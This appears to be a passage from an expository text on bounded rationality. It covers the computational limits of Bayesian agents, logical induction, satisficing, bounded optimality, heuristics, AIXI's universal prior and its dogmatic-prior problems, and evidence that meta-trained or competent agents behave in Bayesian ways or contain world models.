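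The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains how conditional independence reduces the number of probabilities an agent has to store. Suppose the disease is the only thing that connects the symptoms. Once the robot knows whether the patient has the disease, a cough is no further evidence of fever. The robot then needs one credence in the disease and two probabilities for each of the 29 symptoms, one for ill patients and one for well ones, which makes 1 + 2 × 29 = 59 numbers instead of a billion. Bayesian networks extend this method to more complicated cases. They are diagrams with arrows between facts, and the agent stores only the probability of each fact given the facts that point to it.

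### The cost of an answer

A Bayesian network can be easy to store but still hard to compute with. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means a quick method for exact inference on every network would also give us a quick way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many scheduling problems and logic puzzles. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists.

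Suppose a puzzle has 30 switches and a list of rules such as "switch 4 is on or switch 9 is off", and we want to know whether any setting of the switches obeys all the rules. We can build a network in which 30 fair coins set the switches and a light comes on if the setting obeys every rule. The probability that the light comes on is the number of solutions divided by 2³⁰. If we could tell whether this probability is above zero, we would know whether the puzzle has a solution.

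Rough answers are hard to guarantee too, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. Suppose a method could estimate any conditional probability to within 0.49. We use it to estimate the probability that switch 1 is on, given that the light is on. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is above zero, so some solution has switch 1 on. If the estimate is lower, the true probability is below 1, so some solution has it off. We fix the switch in that position and do the same for the next one. After 30 estimates, we have a solution if there is one.

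These results are about the worst case. In the disease network, the robot can find the exact answer with a few dozen multiplications. Exact answers are also easy to compute in any network without loops in which each fact depends directly on only a few others. On many other networks, random sampling gives good estimates, though without a guarantee. Any non-Bayesian method that gave the same answers would have to solve the same problems. But the results make it very unlikely that a limited agent could conform to the theory in every environment it might meet.

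A defender can reply that the theory only specifies which act to choose, so the agent doesn't have to calculate anything. A musician who tried to work out the expected utility of each note would ruin her performance. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that habits, plans and rules of thumb are often efficient ways to maximise expected utility. Someone who has decided to walk to the shop for soap can keep walking unless something unexpected happens. This reply is good for familiar situations, where experience has had time to correct bad habits, but less convincing for new ones.

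The theory also gives an agent no guidance on when to think. Suppose a traveller can turn left, turn right, or stop to work out which is better. An ideal agent already knows, so stopping would only waste her time. The theory therefore assigns no value to calculation, though a real traveller with an unfamiliar map may do well to stop for a minute.

### Certain of every theorem

Suppose someone offers you £100 for the prime factors of 82,717 and gives you ten seconds. The answer is 181 and 457. It follows from simple facts about arithmetic that you are sure of, so the laws of probability require you to be sure of it too. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force a draw. The laws of probability also require every chess player to know which of these is true, so two ideal Bayesians would know the result of their game before the first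 move.

The laws of probability require an agent to be certain of every logical truth, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. It comes from the law that nobody should be more confident of a claim than of something that follows from it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this claim is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent must be as sure of it as she is of that sum. If it is false, her credence must be 0. Most people who haven't calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a credence of 0.1, which the laws forbid in either case.

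The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a draft of a 1967 paper in which Savage noted that, to follow the theory, a person forced to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it, even if the work cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

The Dutch book argument leads to the same requirement. Suppose a woman thinks $0.10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit will sell her the ticket if the digit isn't a 7 and buy it from her if it is. The digit isn't a matter of chance, so he is certain to profit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) concludes that only a logically omniscient agent could avoid every bet of this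 kind.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed counting a world as "personally possible" for an agent if she hasn't yet ruled it out by observation or reasoning. A set of bets is then a sign of irrationality only if it loses money in every world personally possible for her. The woman hasn't ruled out a 7 or any other digit, so she can pay $0.10 for the ticket without being irrational.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this idea into a version of Bayesianism. In his example, a student uses a truth table to test whether the formula ((p → q) → p) → p is a logical truth, which it is if it comes out true in all four rows. Suppose the student begins with a credence of 0.8 that it is a logical truth and, for each row, a credence of 0.05 that it fails in that row only. The student then conditionalizes on the result of each row, just as on an observation.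 When the first two rows come out true, the 0.8 rises to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. It rises to about 0.94 after the third row and to 1 after the fourth.

Hacking's proposal seems too lenient, because an agent who never thinks will never rule anything out. Pettigrew's solution applies Good's theorem about free evidence to reasoning. Suppose the woman will win $1 if she names the digit correctly. A guess is worth $0.10, so finding the digit is worth another $0.90. We can criticise her for guessing if a table of digits is on her desk, but not if she would need an afternoon to calculate the answer. Thinking takes an ideal agent no time or effort, so it is always worthwhile, and Pettigrew therefore still requires ideal agents to be logically omniscient.

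This explains both why the requirement seems right for ideal agents and why it seems absurd for people. But the proposal works best when the agent can estimate in advance what her thinking will achieve. A mathematician who wonders whether to spend a year on a conjecture has no such estimate. The proposal also includes no rule for what credence she should have in the conjecture before she finds a proof.

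### Prices that no quick trader can beat

Logical induction is an attempt to fill this gap. A program publishes daily prices for tickets on mathematical claims. Each ticket pays $1 if its claim is true, and its price is the program's credence in that claim. A separate program slowly proves theorems. Other programs trade the tickets, and each must choose its trades in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days passed. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses don't, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems proved so far. The program that sets the prices is a logical inductor if no trader within the time limit exploits the market.

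Suppose the market always charged $0.30 for a ticket on a claim of the form "this digit of π is a 7", and nobody could quickly predict distant digits. A trader could sell a ticket, wait for the theorem-prover to reach that digit, and then sell another. It would pay out on about one ticket in ten, so its total profit would grow without limit, by an average of $0.20 per ticket. A logical inductor's prices for these tickets must therefore approach $0.10. If the price of a single ticket kept swinging between $0.40 and $0.60, a trader could also profit without limit by repeatedly buying low and selling high. So each ticket's price eventually settles down, and the prices the tickets settle at obey the laws of probability.

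Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a market exists by describing how to run one. Their algorithm pools all the quick traders into one fund, which limits each trader's losses and gives smaller shares to those further down the list. Every day the algorithm searches for prices at which the fund's trades can earn at most $1/2 on the first day, $1/4 on the second, $1/8 on the third and so on, so the fund's total profit never reaches $1. Suitable prices always exist because the traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. No quick trader can make unlimited profits, because the fund holds a share in each trader and its losses on the others are limited, so its own profits would then be unlimited too.

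Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It wastes computing power, has no way to select which questions to work on, and has its good properties only in the long run. The criterion itself also allows early prices to be meaningless for any finite time. If we replaced the first million days of prices with random numbers, the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a limited amount in a million days. So a mathematician can't use the criterion to judge whether her credence in a conjecture today is reasonable.

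Still, the result answers part of Savage's question. An agent can, without paradox, be uncertain about mathematics and improve its credences by thinking. Its credences will eventually conform to probability theory if it is protected from quick traders, which is a much weaker condition than protection from every Dutch book. On any particular day, however, the credences may be incoherent, and the algorithm doesn't reach them by conditionalizing on a fixed prior.

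*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) applies a similar idea to choice. The agent faces a series of decisions, which may include bets on digits of π or games against opponents who can predict it. It considers hypotheses that predict high rewards for particular choices. Roughly, a rational agent must keep testing every hypothesis that it could compute efficiently, and follow the ones whose predicted rewards it actually receives. This standard doesn't require logical omniscience, and it avoids the contradictions that arise when an agent's environment contains a description of the agent. But it too applies only in the long run, so an agent could meet it despite choosing badly for years.

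### Good enough

An agent with a deadline needs a standard for judging what she does now. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote in 1955 that economists should replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with an account of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms really have. He proposed that people satisfice, which means they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it.

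Suppose a woman is looking for a flat. She would score each one from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and each viewing costs her 2 points in time and trouble. The table shows how she does on average with three aspiration levels:

| Takes the first flat that scores at least | Score | Viewings | Score minus cost of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 80 | 90 | 5 | 80 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 20 | 57.5 |

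The best level is 80. If she has found a flat that scores 80, another viewing has a 20% chance of turning up a better one, by 10 points on average. The expected gain is therefore 2 points, which equals the 2 points we deduct for each viewing. Satisficing at this level maximises expected utility once we include these deductions. But she can work out the best level only if she knows how flats vary. Simon suggested that people instead raise their aspirations when good options are easy to find and lower them when they are not. She can do this without probabilities, and she will lose little if she ends up somewhat too low. A level of 60 lowers her expected score by 5 points, compared with 22.5 for a level of 95.

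I. J. Good made the time and effort of thinking part of the theory. An agent has what he called Type II rationality if she maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and effort her own reasoning takes. For example, a chess player with ten minutes left should keep studying a move only while she expects that to help her more than saving the time for later moves. But deciding how long to study also takes time, as does deciding how much time to give that decision, so she would never move if she had to justify every step.

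A chess player who must decide how long to think about a move, and how long to spend on that decision, can stop the regress with a rule she doesn't question during the game, such as spending no more than a minute on an ordinary move. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this approach precise with a standard called bounded optimality, which applies to an agent's program instead of its individual choices. For a given machine and range of environments, the best program is the one with the highest expected utility when run on that machine, including any losses from being slow. A program that finds decent chess moves in time is therefore better than one that finds perfect moves after the clock has run out. Every machine has a program that meets this standard, whereas AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward, needs more computation than any machine could perform.

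The regress disappears because the program doesn't have to justify itself while it runs. But the designer still needs a prior over environments, and finding the best program may be much harder than any problem the program will solve. The standard is therefore more useful for judging agents from outside than for advising them. The best program may also make a foolish choice in some rare situation, if ignoring such situations saves enough time to outweigh the loss.

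The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths apply the same standard to people, an approach they call resource rationality. They ask which mental strategy would make the best use of a brain's limited resources, then compare it with what people do. This can make an apparent bias look sensible. For example, someone might estimate a distance by starting from a number they have just encountered and adjusting it step by step. They should stop once the extra accuracy from another step would no longer justify the time and effort, so their estimate will usually stay too close to the starting number.

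*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a similar suggestion about Ellsberg's urn. An agent can easily see that a bet on red has a one in three chance of winning, but she may have to think hard about what her evidence implies for black. A general preference for known odds would save her this effort. In Ellsberg's example it would save very little, since nothing in the description favours black over yellow.

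Some researchers measure the cost of thinking by how far a choice departs from habit. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, use this approach to model people who are deciding whether to accept an AI assistant's suggestions. The agent has a default probability q(a) of choosing each act a. She picks new probabilities that maximise her expected utility minus 1/κ times their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the defaults. The result is:

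p(a) ∝ q(a) × exp(κ × U(a))

The number κ represents how much effort the agent makes. Suppose a commuter takes the motorway on 90% of mornings and the back road on the rest, but today the back road is better by 2 units of utility. If κ is 0, she has her usual 10% chance of taking the back road. The chance is about 45% if κ is 1 and about 98% if κ is 3. The formula has the same structure as Bayes' rule, with the default probability as the prior and the exponential term as the likelihood.

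The model is convenient for describing imperfect choice, but it doesn't remove the regress. A commuter who followed it exactly would have found the perfect balance between utility and effort, and the model leaves out the effort of finding that balance. In the model, a choice also counts as effortless if it matches her habits, even if she thought for an hour before making it. Unless researchers measure her defaults separately, they can fit almost any pattern of choices by picking suitable values of q.

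### One sample or three

A simple calculation shows how thinking less can be better. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and each time its evidence makes one lever 70% likely to be the right one. An ideal Bayesian always pulls that lever and succeeds 70% of the time. A limited agent might be unable to calculate the probability but able to imagine possible outcomes. Each imagined outcome is a sample with a 70% chance of favouring the better lever.

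If the agent takes one sample and follows it, it succeeds 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it takes three and follows the majority, it picks the better lever with a probability of 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and succeeds 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 61.4% of the time. Pulling a lever takes a minute, and the last two columns give the average number of successes per minute:

| Samples | Success rate | Sample takes 6 seconds | Sample takes 0.6 seconds |
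|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pull at random) | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 58% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 65.0% | 0.38 | 0.61 |

When a sample takes a tenth as long as an action, one sample is best, and taking three is worse than pulling a lever at random. When a sample takes a hundredth as long as an action, seven are better than three. The psychologist Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that people who decide from very few samples may be using their time well, because sampling takes time they could spend acting.

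The argument assumes there is always another lever to pull. A surgeon with only one decision to make this morning has no reason to maximise successes per minute. Going from one sample to seven would prevent about 7 errors in every 100 such decisions, which is easily worth the extra 36 seconds. An agent that always used a single sample would be reckless in surgery, even though the same habit is efficient with the levers, so it needs some way to recognise high stakes.

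### Does it help to get closer?

If no real agent can reach the Bayesian ideal, its authority depends partly on whether getting closer to it helps. The philosopher Julia Staffel has argued that it does, as long as the agent gets closer in the right way. The gardener had credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and the nearest coherent pair was 0.55 and 0.45. If she moves only halfway, to 0.575 and 0.475, she is still incoherent, but her sure loss to the bookmaker falls from $0.10 to $0.05. Her inaccuracy also falls, from 0.41 to about 0.406 if it rains and from 0.61 to about 0.606 if it doesn't.

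Other ways of becoming more coherent don't have this guarantee. If she lowers only her credence in rain, to 0.5, she becomes perfectly coherent, but her inaccuracy if it rains increases from 0.41 to 0.50.

A partial step can clearly make choices worse, as it did for the doctor who corrected her excessive wariness but still ignored how rare the disease was. Applying Bayes' rule to more of the evidence can also lead to a worse decision. If a quirk of a patient's blood causes every false positive, a second positive result adds no information. A lazy doctor who looks only at the first result therefore correctly leaves him untreated. A more diligent doctor applies Bayes' rule to both results but, to save effort, assumes that the tests err independently. Her credence that he has the disease rises to about 50%, and she treats him, which lowers expected utility by about 1.7 units.

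So "be more Bayesian" is not safe advice by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative standard, used to evaluate judgements, from a prescriptive theory, which recommends how people should make them. It gives the example of Peano's axioms, which are the standard for correct sums, but which nobody would teach to children who struggle with addition. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a child improves with each extra sum they get right, even though correcting only one of two errors that cancel each other out is no improvement.

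Some cognitive scientists explain people's judgements by supposing that the brain approximates Bayesian inference. In one model, people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by running a rough mental simulation just once or a few times. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, argues that the success of such a model wouldn't show that people are rational. We usually call a method an approximation because someone uses it as a deliberate short cut or because it comes very close to the right answer. Both are true when a physicist runs thousands of simulations. Neither is true of the mind's method in this model, which can lead people into well-known fallacies, such as judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone.

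The lever example supports his point. Suppose the agent treats its single sample as certain, so that its credence in the better lever is 1 after 70% of samples and 0 after the rest. Its expected squared error is then 0.42, compared with 0.21 for the ideal credence of 0.7 and 0.25 for an uninformed credence of 0.5. The agent would have more accurate beliefs if it ignored its samples, although it chooses better by following them.

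Levy also objects that resource rationality judges thinking by how well it serves the agent's goals, whereas he is asking whether her beliefs fit her evidence. He thinks science and some other activities still need this stricter standard. His objection is fair against anyone who cites resource rationality as proof that people's beliefs are reasonable. It is weaker against a theory of choice, because such a theory is meant to judge how well choices serve the agent's goals.

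Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, similarly distinguish theories that require consistency from theories based on how well people achieve their goals. They report that researchers lack evidence that the incoherence people show in practice harms them. But they point out that in medicine and the law, people want decisions that are as good as possible, not merely adequate or expedient. The ideal therefore matters most when an error would have serious consequences and there is time to think.

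### When simple rules win

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can beat a complex method even when time and memory are unlimited. One such rule, take-the-best, uses only the most reliable clue that differs between the options. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person might first check whether either is the national capital. If that doesn't separate them, she moves on to the next clue, such as whether each has a top football team. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule on 20 sets of data about cities, schools and other subjects. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs every clue. On the cases used to set up both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

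The complex method is less accurate because it fits the random noise in its data along with the real pattern. Suppose a café owner wants to know how many extra hot drinks she sells for each degree the temperature drops. The true figure is 1.2, and her rule of thumb is 1. If she uses the rule, her squared error is always 0.2² = 0.04. If she relies only on her records, and each day's record has a standard error of 1, her squared error averages 1/n after n days. The rule is more accurate on average until she has 25 days of records.

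A Bayesian can reply that the owner has a third choice, which is to combine the two. Suppose her prior is a bell curve centred on 1, and she expects the rule to be off by about 0.2. The table gives the average squared error of each method:

| Days of records | Rule of thumb | Records alone | Bayesian combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.029 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

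A rule of thumb can be seen as a prior so strong that no evidence can change it, which does well when evidence is scarce and the prior is nearly right. In 2018, Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that take-the-best and another simple rule are what certain Bayesian models become when their priors are infinitely strong. When they tested priors of different strengths, intermediate ones usually predicted best, which suggests that it is better to give weak clues a little weight than to ignore them.

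This convincingly explains why simple rules succeed, and they no longer seem to beat Bayesian inference in principle. But the owner's combination did well because she had a good idea of how wrong her rule might be. If she had expected it to be off by only about 0.05, her average squared error after 100 days would have been 0.026, more than twice the error from using the records alone.

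## Is intelligence the maximisation of expected utility?

The café owner needed a prior only for her sales of hot drinks. An intelligent agent should cope with many kinds of situation, including ones it knows little about, so a Bayesian theory of intelligence needs a prior that suits all of them. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed one that covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones higher probability. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), he argued that AIXI, the agent that uses this prior, is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible".

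If Hutter is right, becoming more intelligent means coming closer to maximising expected utility under this prior. That could be a good definition of intelligence even if no capable agent works this way and nobody could build one that does. We need separate evidence to show that Bayesian calculation explains how capable agents succeed, or that engineers should build it into their machines.

### One prior for every environment

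In each round, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward from its environment. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. AIXI considers every such rule that a computer program can express. The complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. AIXI gives the environment a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

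These weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a test question about which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. We prefer 10 because it comes from a much simpler rule.

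AIXI revises its weights by Bayes' rule after each round and follows the plan with the highest expected total reward:

AIXI's plan = the π with the highest Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is a plan for everything the agent might observe, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward from following it in environment μ. The sum is over all environments. This is the expected utility formula with environments as states and reward as utility.

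Shane Legg and Hutter use the same sum to measure the intelligence of any agent. They surveyed some 70 definitions and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The total reward in each environment can't exceed 1. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many. A simple program that records which acts have led to reward gets a higher score, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but this isn't independent evidence that it is intelligent, because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI's equations.

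The measure uses expected reward because intelligent choices sometimes turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or no?" He hands over the note after every "yes" and keeps it after every "no". By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will have learned to say "yes". If the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth, a player too dim to notice the pattern might survive by luck, but that wouldn't make the player more intelligent.

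The measure places no restrictions on how an agent works inside, so the agent needn't calculate anything, even though the examiner calculates expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a program could come as close as we like to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's moves for enough of the early rounds and looking them up. So even someone who accepts the definition can deny that intelligent agents have credences and utilities.

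Legg and Hutter also leave out the resources that thinking requires, which were central to Simon's account of rational behaviour. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent for having a smaller brain. This is reasonable for a definition, but it makes AIXI a poor guide to building an agent. No program can compute AIXI, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter described a version with limits on time and program length, but its computing time still grows exponentially. The intelligence measure can't be computed exactly either, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

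### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose one machine needs 2 bits to describe a maze and 5 bits to describe a market, so the maze has a weight of 1/4 and the market 1/32. Another machine could reverse these lengths. A navigator earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the market, and a trader earns 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 in the market. Counting only these two environments, their scores are:

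| Reference machine | Navigator | Trader |
|---|---|---|
| Maze 2 bits, market 5 bits | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.228 | 0.1/4 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.053 |
| Maze 5 bits, market 2 bits | 0.9/32 + 0.1/4 ≈ 0.053 | 0.1/32 + 0.9/4 ≈ 0.228 |

The choice of machine matters less for an agent that only makes predictions. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other by running a fixed translation program, so changing machines adds at most a constant to the length of every description. If the sequence being predicted follows a rule that a program can express, the number of wrong predictions changes by at most a constant. Evidence eventually corrects a bad start because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it predicted, whereas an agent that acts sees only the results of the acts it tries.

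Leike and Hutter used this difference to construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Suppose AIXI can pull a left lever that gives an average reward of 0.3 or a right lever that gives an average of 0.9. On a suitably chosen machine, AIXI starts with a credence of 10/11 that any pull of the right lever will reduce its reward to zero forever. Since the reward is never more than 1, pulling the right lever has an expected value of at most 1/11, or about 0.09. AIXI therefore keeps pulling the left lever. Its credence in the disaster stays at 10/11, because pulling the left lever produces the same observations whether or not the right lever is safe.

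The same construction works for any plan that a program can carry out, as long as the plan's expected reward doesn't fall too low. For example, AIXI could predict only a third of the digits in a sequence of 0s and 1s correctly, when random guessing would get half right. So some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on Legg and Hutter's measure. An agent that does nothing also scores close to the maximum on some reference machines.

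Dominance doesn't help rank these agents either. In the blood-test example, it ruled out treating only after a negative result. But when the states include every computable environment, it rules out no plan, because for any two different plans, the first earns more reward than the second in some environment. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is only a "relative theory of intelligence".

A defender can reply that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem in 2007, but they expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. However, it is hard to say which machines are natural without first choosing one to judge the others by. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by comparing how easily machines can imitate one another, but his method turned out to give no answer. We could require a short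 translation to and from some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard. Even that requirement might not exclude a dogma as simple as "do nothing", which takes few bits to describe.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp follows a Bayesian plan but sometimes departs from it to experiment. In every computable environment, and with any reference machine, the average gap between its expected future reward and the best still available shrinks towards zero. But it has to try acts that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap, since the best reward still available there may be close to zero. An agent that always maximises expected utility may never discover that its prior is bad, but exploring enough to find out may destroy the agent.

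Dominitz and Manski object to favouring simple environments at all. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. In a medical trial, the simplest assumption about patients who dropped out is that they resemble the rest, but its simplicity is no evidence of why they left. Hutter's defenders can answer that infinitely many environments can't all get equal weight, since the total would be infinite, so all but a limited number must get tiny weights. This is true, but the favoured environments needn't be the ones that are simple on a particular machine.

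### Do capable agents become Bayesian?

Even if AIXI fails as a definition, agents might become more Bayesian as they become more capable. Some evidence comes from meta-learning, in which engineers train a neural network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Suppose they train a network to forecast tosses of coins whose biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. After three heads in a row, the forecast with the lowest average squared error is a 4/5 chance of another head. Bayes' rule gives the same forecast for a prior that treats every bias as equally likely. Training that reduces the average error therefore pushes the network towards 4/5, although nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule. If all the training coins had been fair, it would have learned to forecast 1/2.

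*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested such networks on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like ideal Bayesians and had a similar computational structure, in the sense that one system could approximately simulate the other. The similar structure is better evidence than matching behaviour alone, because behaviour that matches in some conditions may not match in others. The clinic that treats after two positive tests, for example, matches the Bayesian doctor only until the disease becomes more common.

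However, whether training produces a Bayesian agent depends on the goal of the training. The coin network approaches the Bayesian answer because its training minimises average error over a fixed mixture of tasks, which amounts to maximising an expected utility. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes changes to meta-training that instead produced agents sensitive to risk, like Buchak's, or to ambiguity, like the people in Ellsberg's example who prefer known odds.

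A more general link between competence and probabilities is supported by a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025). If an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can observe how it responds to different goals can work out a world model, meaning the approximate probability that each act in each state will lead to each other state. Reacting to what it senses therefore can't fully explain such an agent's success. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that a machine can behave intelligently in this way, and that the world is its own best model.

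The proof works by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose a robot's door sometimes sticks, and we want to know how likely the robot's push is to open it. We let the robot choose between two tasks that involve ten pushes:

- Press the green button first, and succeed if the door opens at most k times.
- Press the red button first, and succeed if the door opens more than k times.

If a perfectly competent robot presses red when k is 6 and green when k is 7, the door must have at least a 50% chance of opening seven or more times and at least a 50% chance of opening seven or fewer times. Both are true only if each push has a chance of between about 64.5% and 74% of opening the door. Longer tasks give a more precise estimate.

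For an agent that isn't perfect, let δ be its maximum failure rate. This means that its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is the true probability and the agent can handle goals with up to n steps, the theorem guarantees that:

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals of up to 101 steps, and 0.7 percentage points for goals of up to 10,001 steps. But the agent can be badly wrong about rare events. If an event has a 0.1% chance, the error for goals of up to 101 steps could be nearly five times that probability.

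The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, although the estimate is less accurate for agents that randomise. Richens and colleagues also proved that the theorem fails for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next act. Such an agent can perform perfectly without its behaviour revealing any probabilities, so Brooks may still be right about reflexes.

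This is a better argument for probabilities than a representation theorem in one respect, since it assumes only that the agent is competent, not that its preferences obey Savage's axioms. But it defines competence by the agent's chance of achieving a goal, which is the agent's expected utility if success is worth 1 and failure 0. The theorem therefore assumes that an agent nearly maximises expected utility for each of many goals, and shows that the agent's behaviour encodes accurate probabilities.

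A world model is also much less than the Bayesian theory requires. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many kinds of model, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. The model that Richens and colleagues recover describes one environment, whereas a prior assigns credences to many possible environments. The theorem doesn't show that the agent learned by conditionalizing, or that it consults the model when it acts. It also doesn't show that the agent has a utility function, since someone else supplies the goals.

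Behaviour in one environment also needn't reveal what an agent would do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work in its usual patients. They then ask what it would do for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the system has seen but recommend opposite treatments for these patients:

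| Good outcomes | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Someone who has watched the system treat only its usual patients can't tell which model it would use. The system may maximise expected utility in both cases, but knowing this isn't enough to predict what it will do.

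### Learning without a prior

An agent can also learn well without believing any of its hypotheses. Suppose a woman has to predict each day, for 1,000 days, whether it will rain, and she can consult ten forecasters. She knows nothing about them and suspects some may be trying to mislead her. She gives each one a weight of 1, and whenever a forecaster is wrong, she reduces that forecaster's weight by about 13%. Each day she picks a forecaster at random, with probability proportional to weight, and copies that forecaster's prediction.

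This method, called Hedge, limits her expected regret, where regret here means how many more mistakes she makes than the best forecaster in hindsight. With T days and N forecasters, the limit is √(T × ln N / 2), or about 34 mistakes in this case. It holds for any weather, including weather chosen by an opponent who knows her method but can't foresee her random picks. She doesn't need a prior over the weather, and the forecasters needn't follow any consistent pattern.

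The woman's weights are exactly the posteriors of someone who starts with equal credence in ten hypotheses, each of which is that a different forecaster has an independent 53.4% chance of being right each day. Her updating is Bayesian in form, but she doesn't believe any of these hypotheses, and the guarantee holds even if they are all false. She also chooses at random, which an expected utility maximiser never needs to do. If she always followed a rule that involved no chance, an opponent who knew it could make her wrong on all 1,000 days, even though always predicting rain or always predicting dry weather, one or the other, would have been right on at least 500 of them.

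Regret guarantees are good evidence that successful learning doesn't require a prior that the agent believes. They don't show that learning can do without assumptions, because the woman is only guaranteed to predict about as well as her best forecaster. If all ten forecasters are hopeless, she can meet the guarantee and still do badly. Hedge's guarantee also assumes that her choice today doesn't change her options tomorrow, so it doesn't protect her from the traps that endanger an exploring agent.

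### Thinking of the possibilities

Hedge needs a list of forecasters, just as a Bayesian needs a list of hypotheses. Dominitz and Manski argue that intelligence lies mainly in drawing up such lists. In their view, once someone has fixed the options, the possible states and the utilities, using expected utility is no more or less intelligent than using maximin or minimax regret. Nor do they see the calculation as a sign of intelligence, since people have long used abacuses and slide rules for it. They think an intelligent decision maker starts with a realistic set of possibilities, which includes the serious ones but not so many that useful information is wasted.

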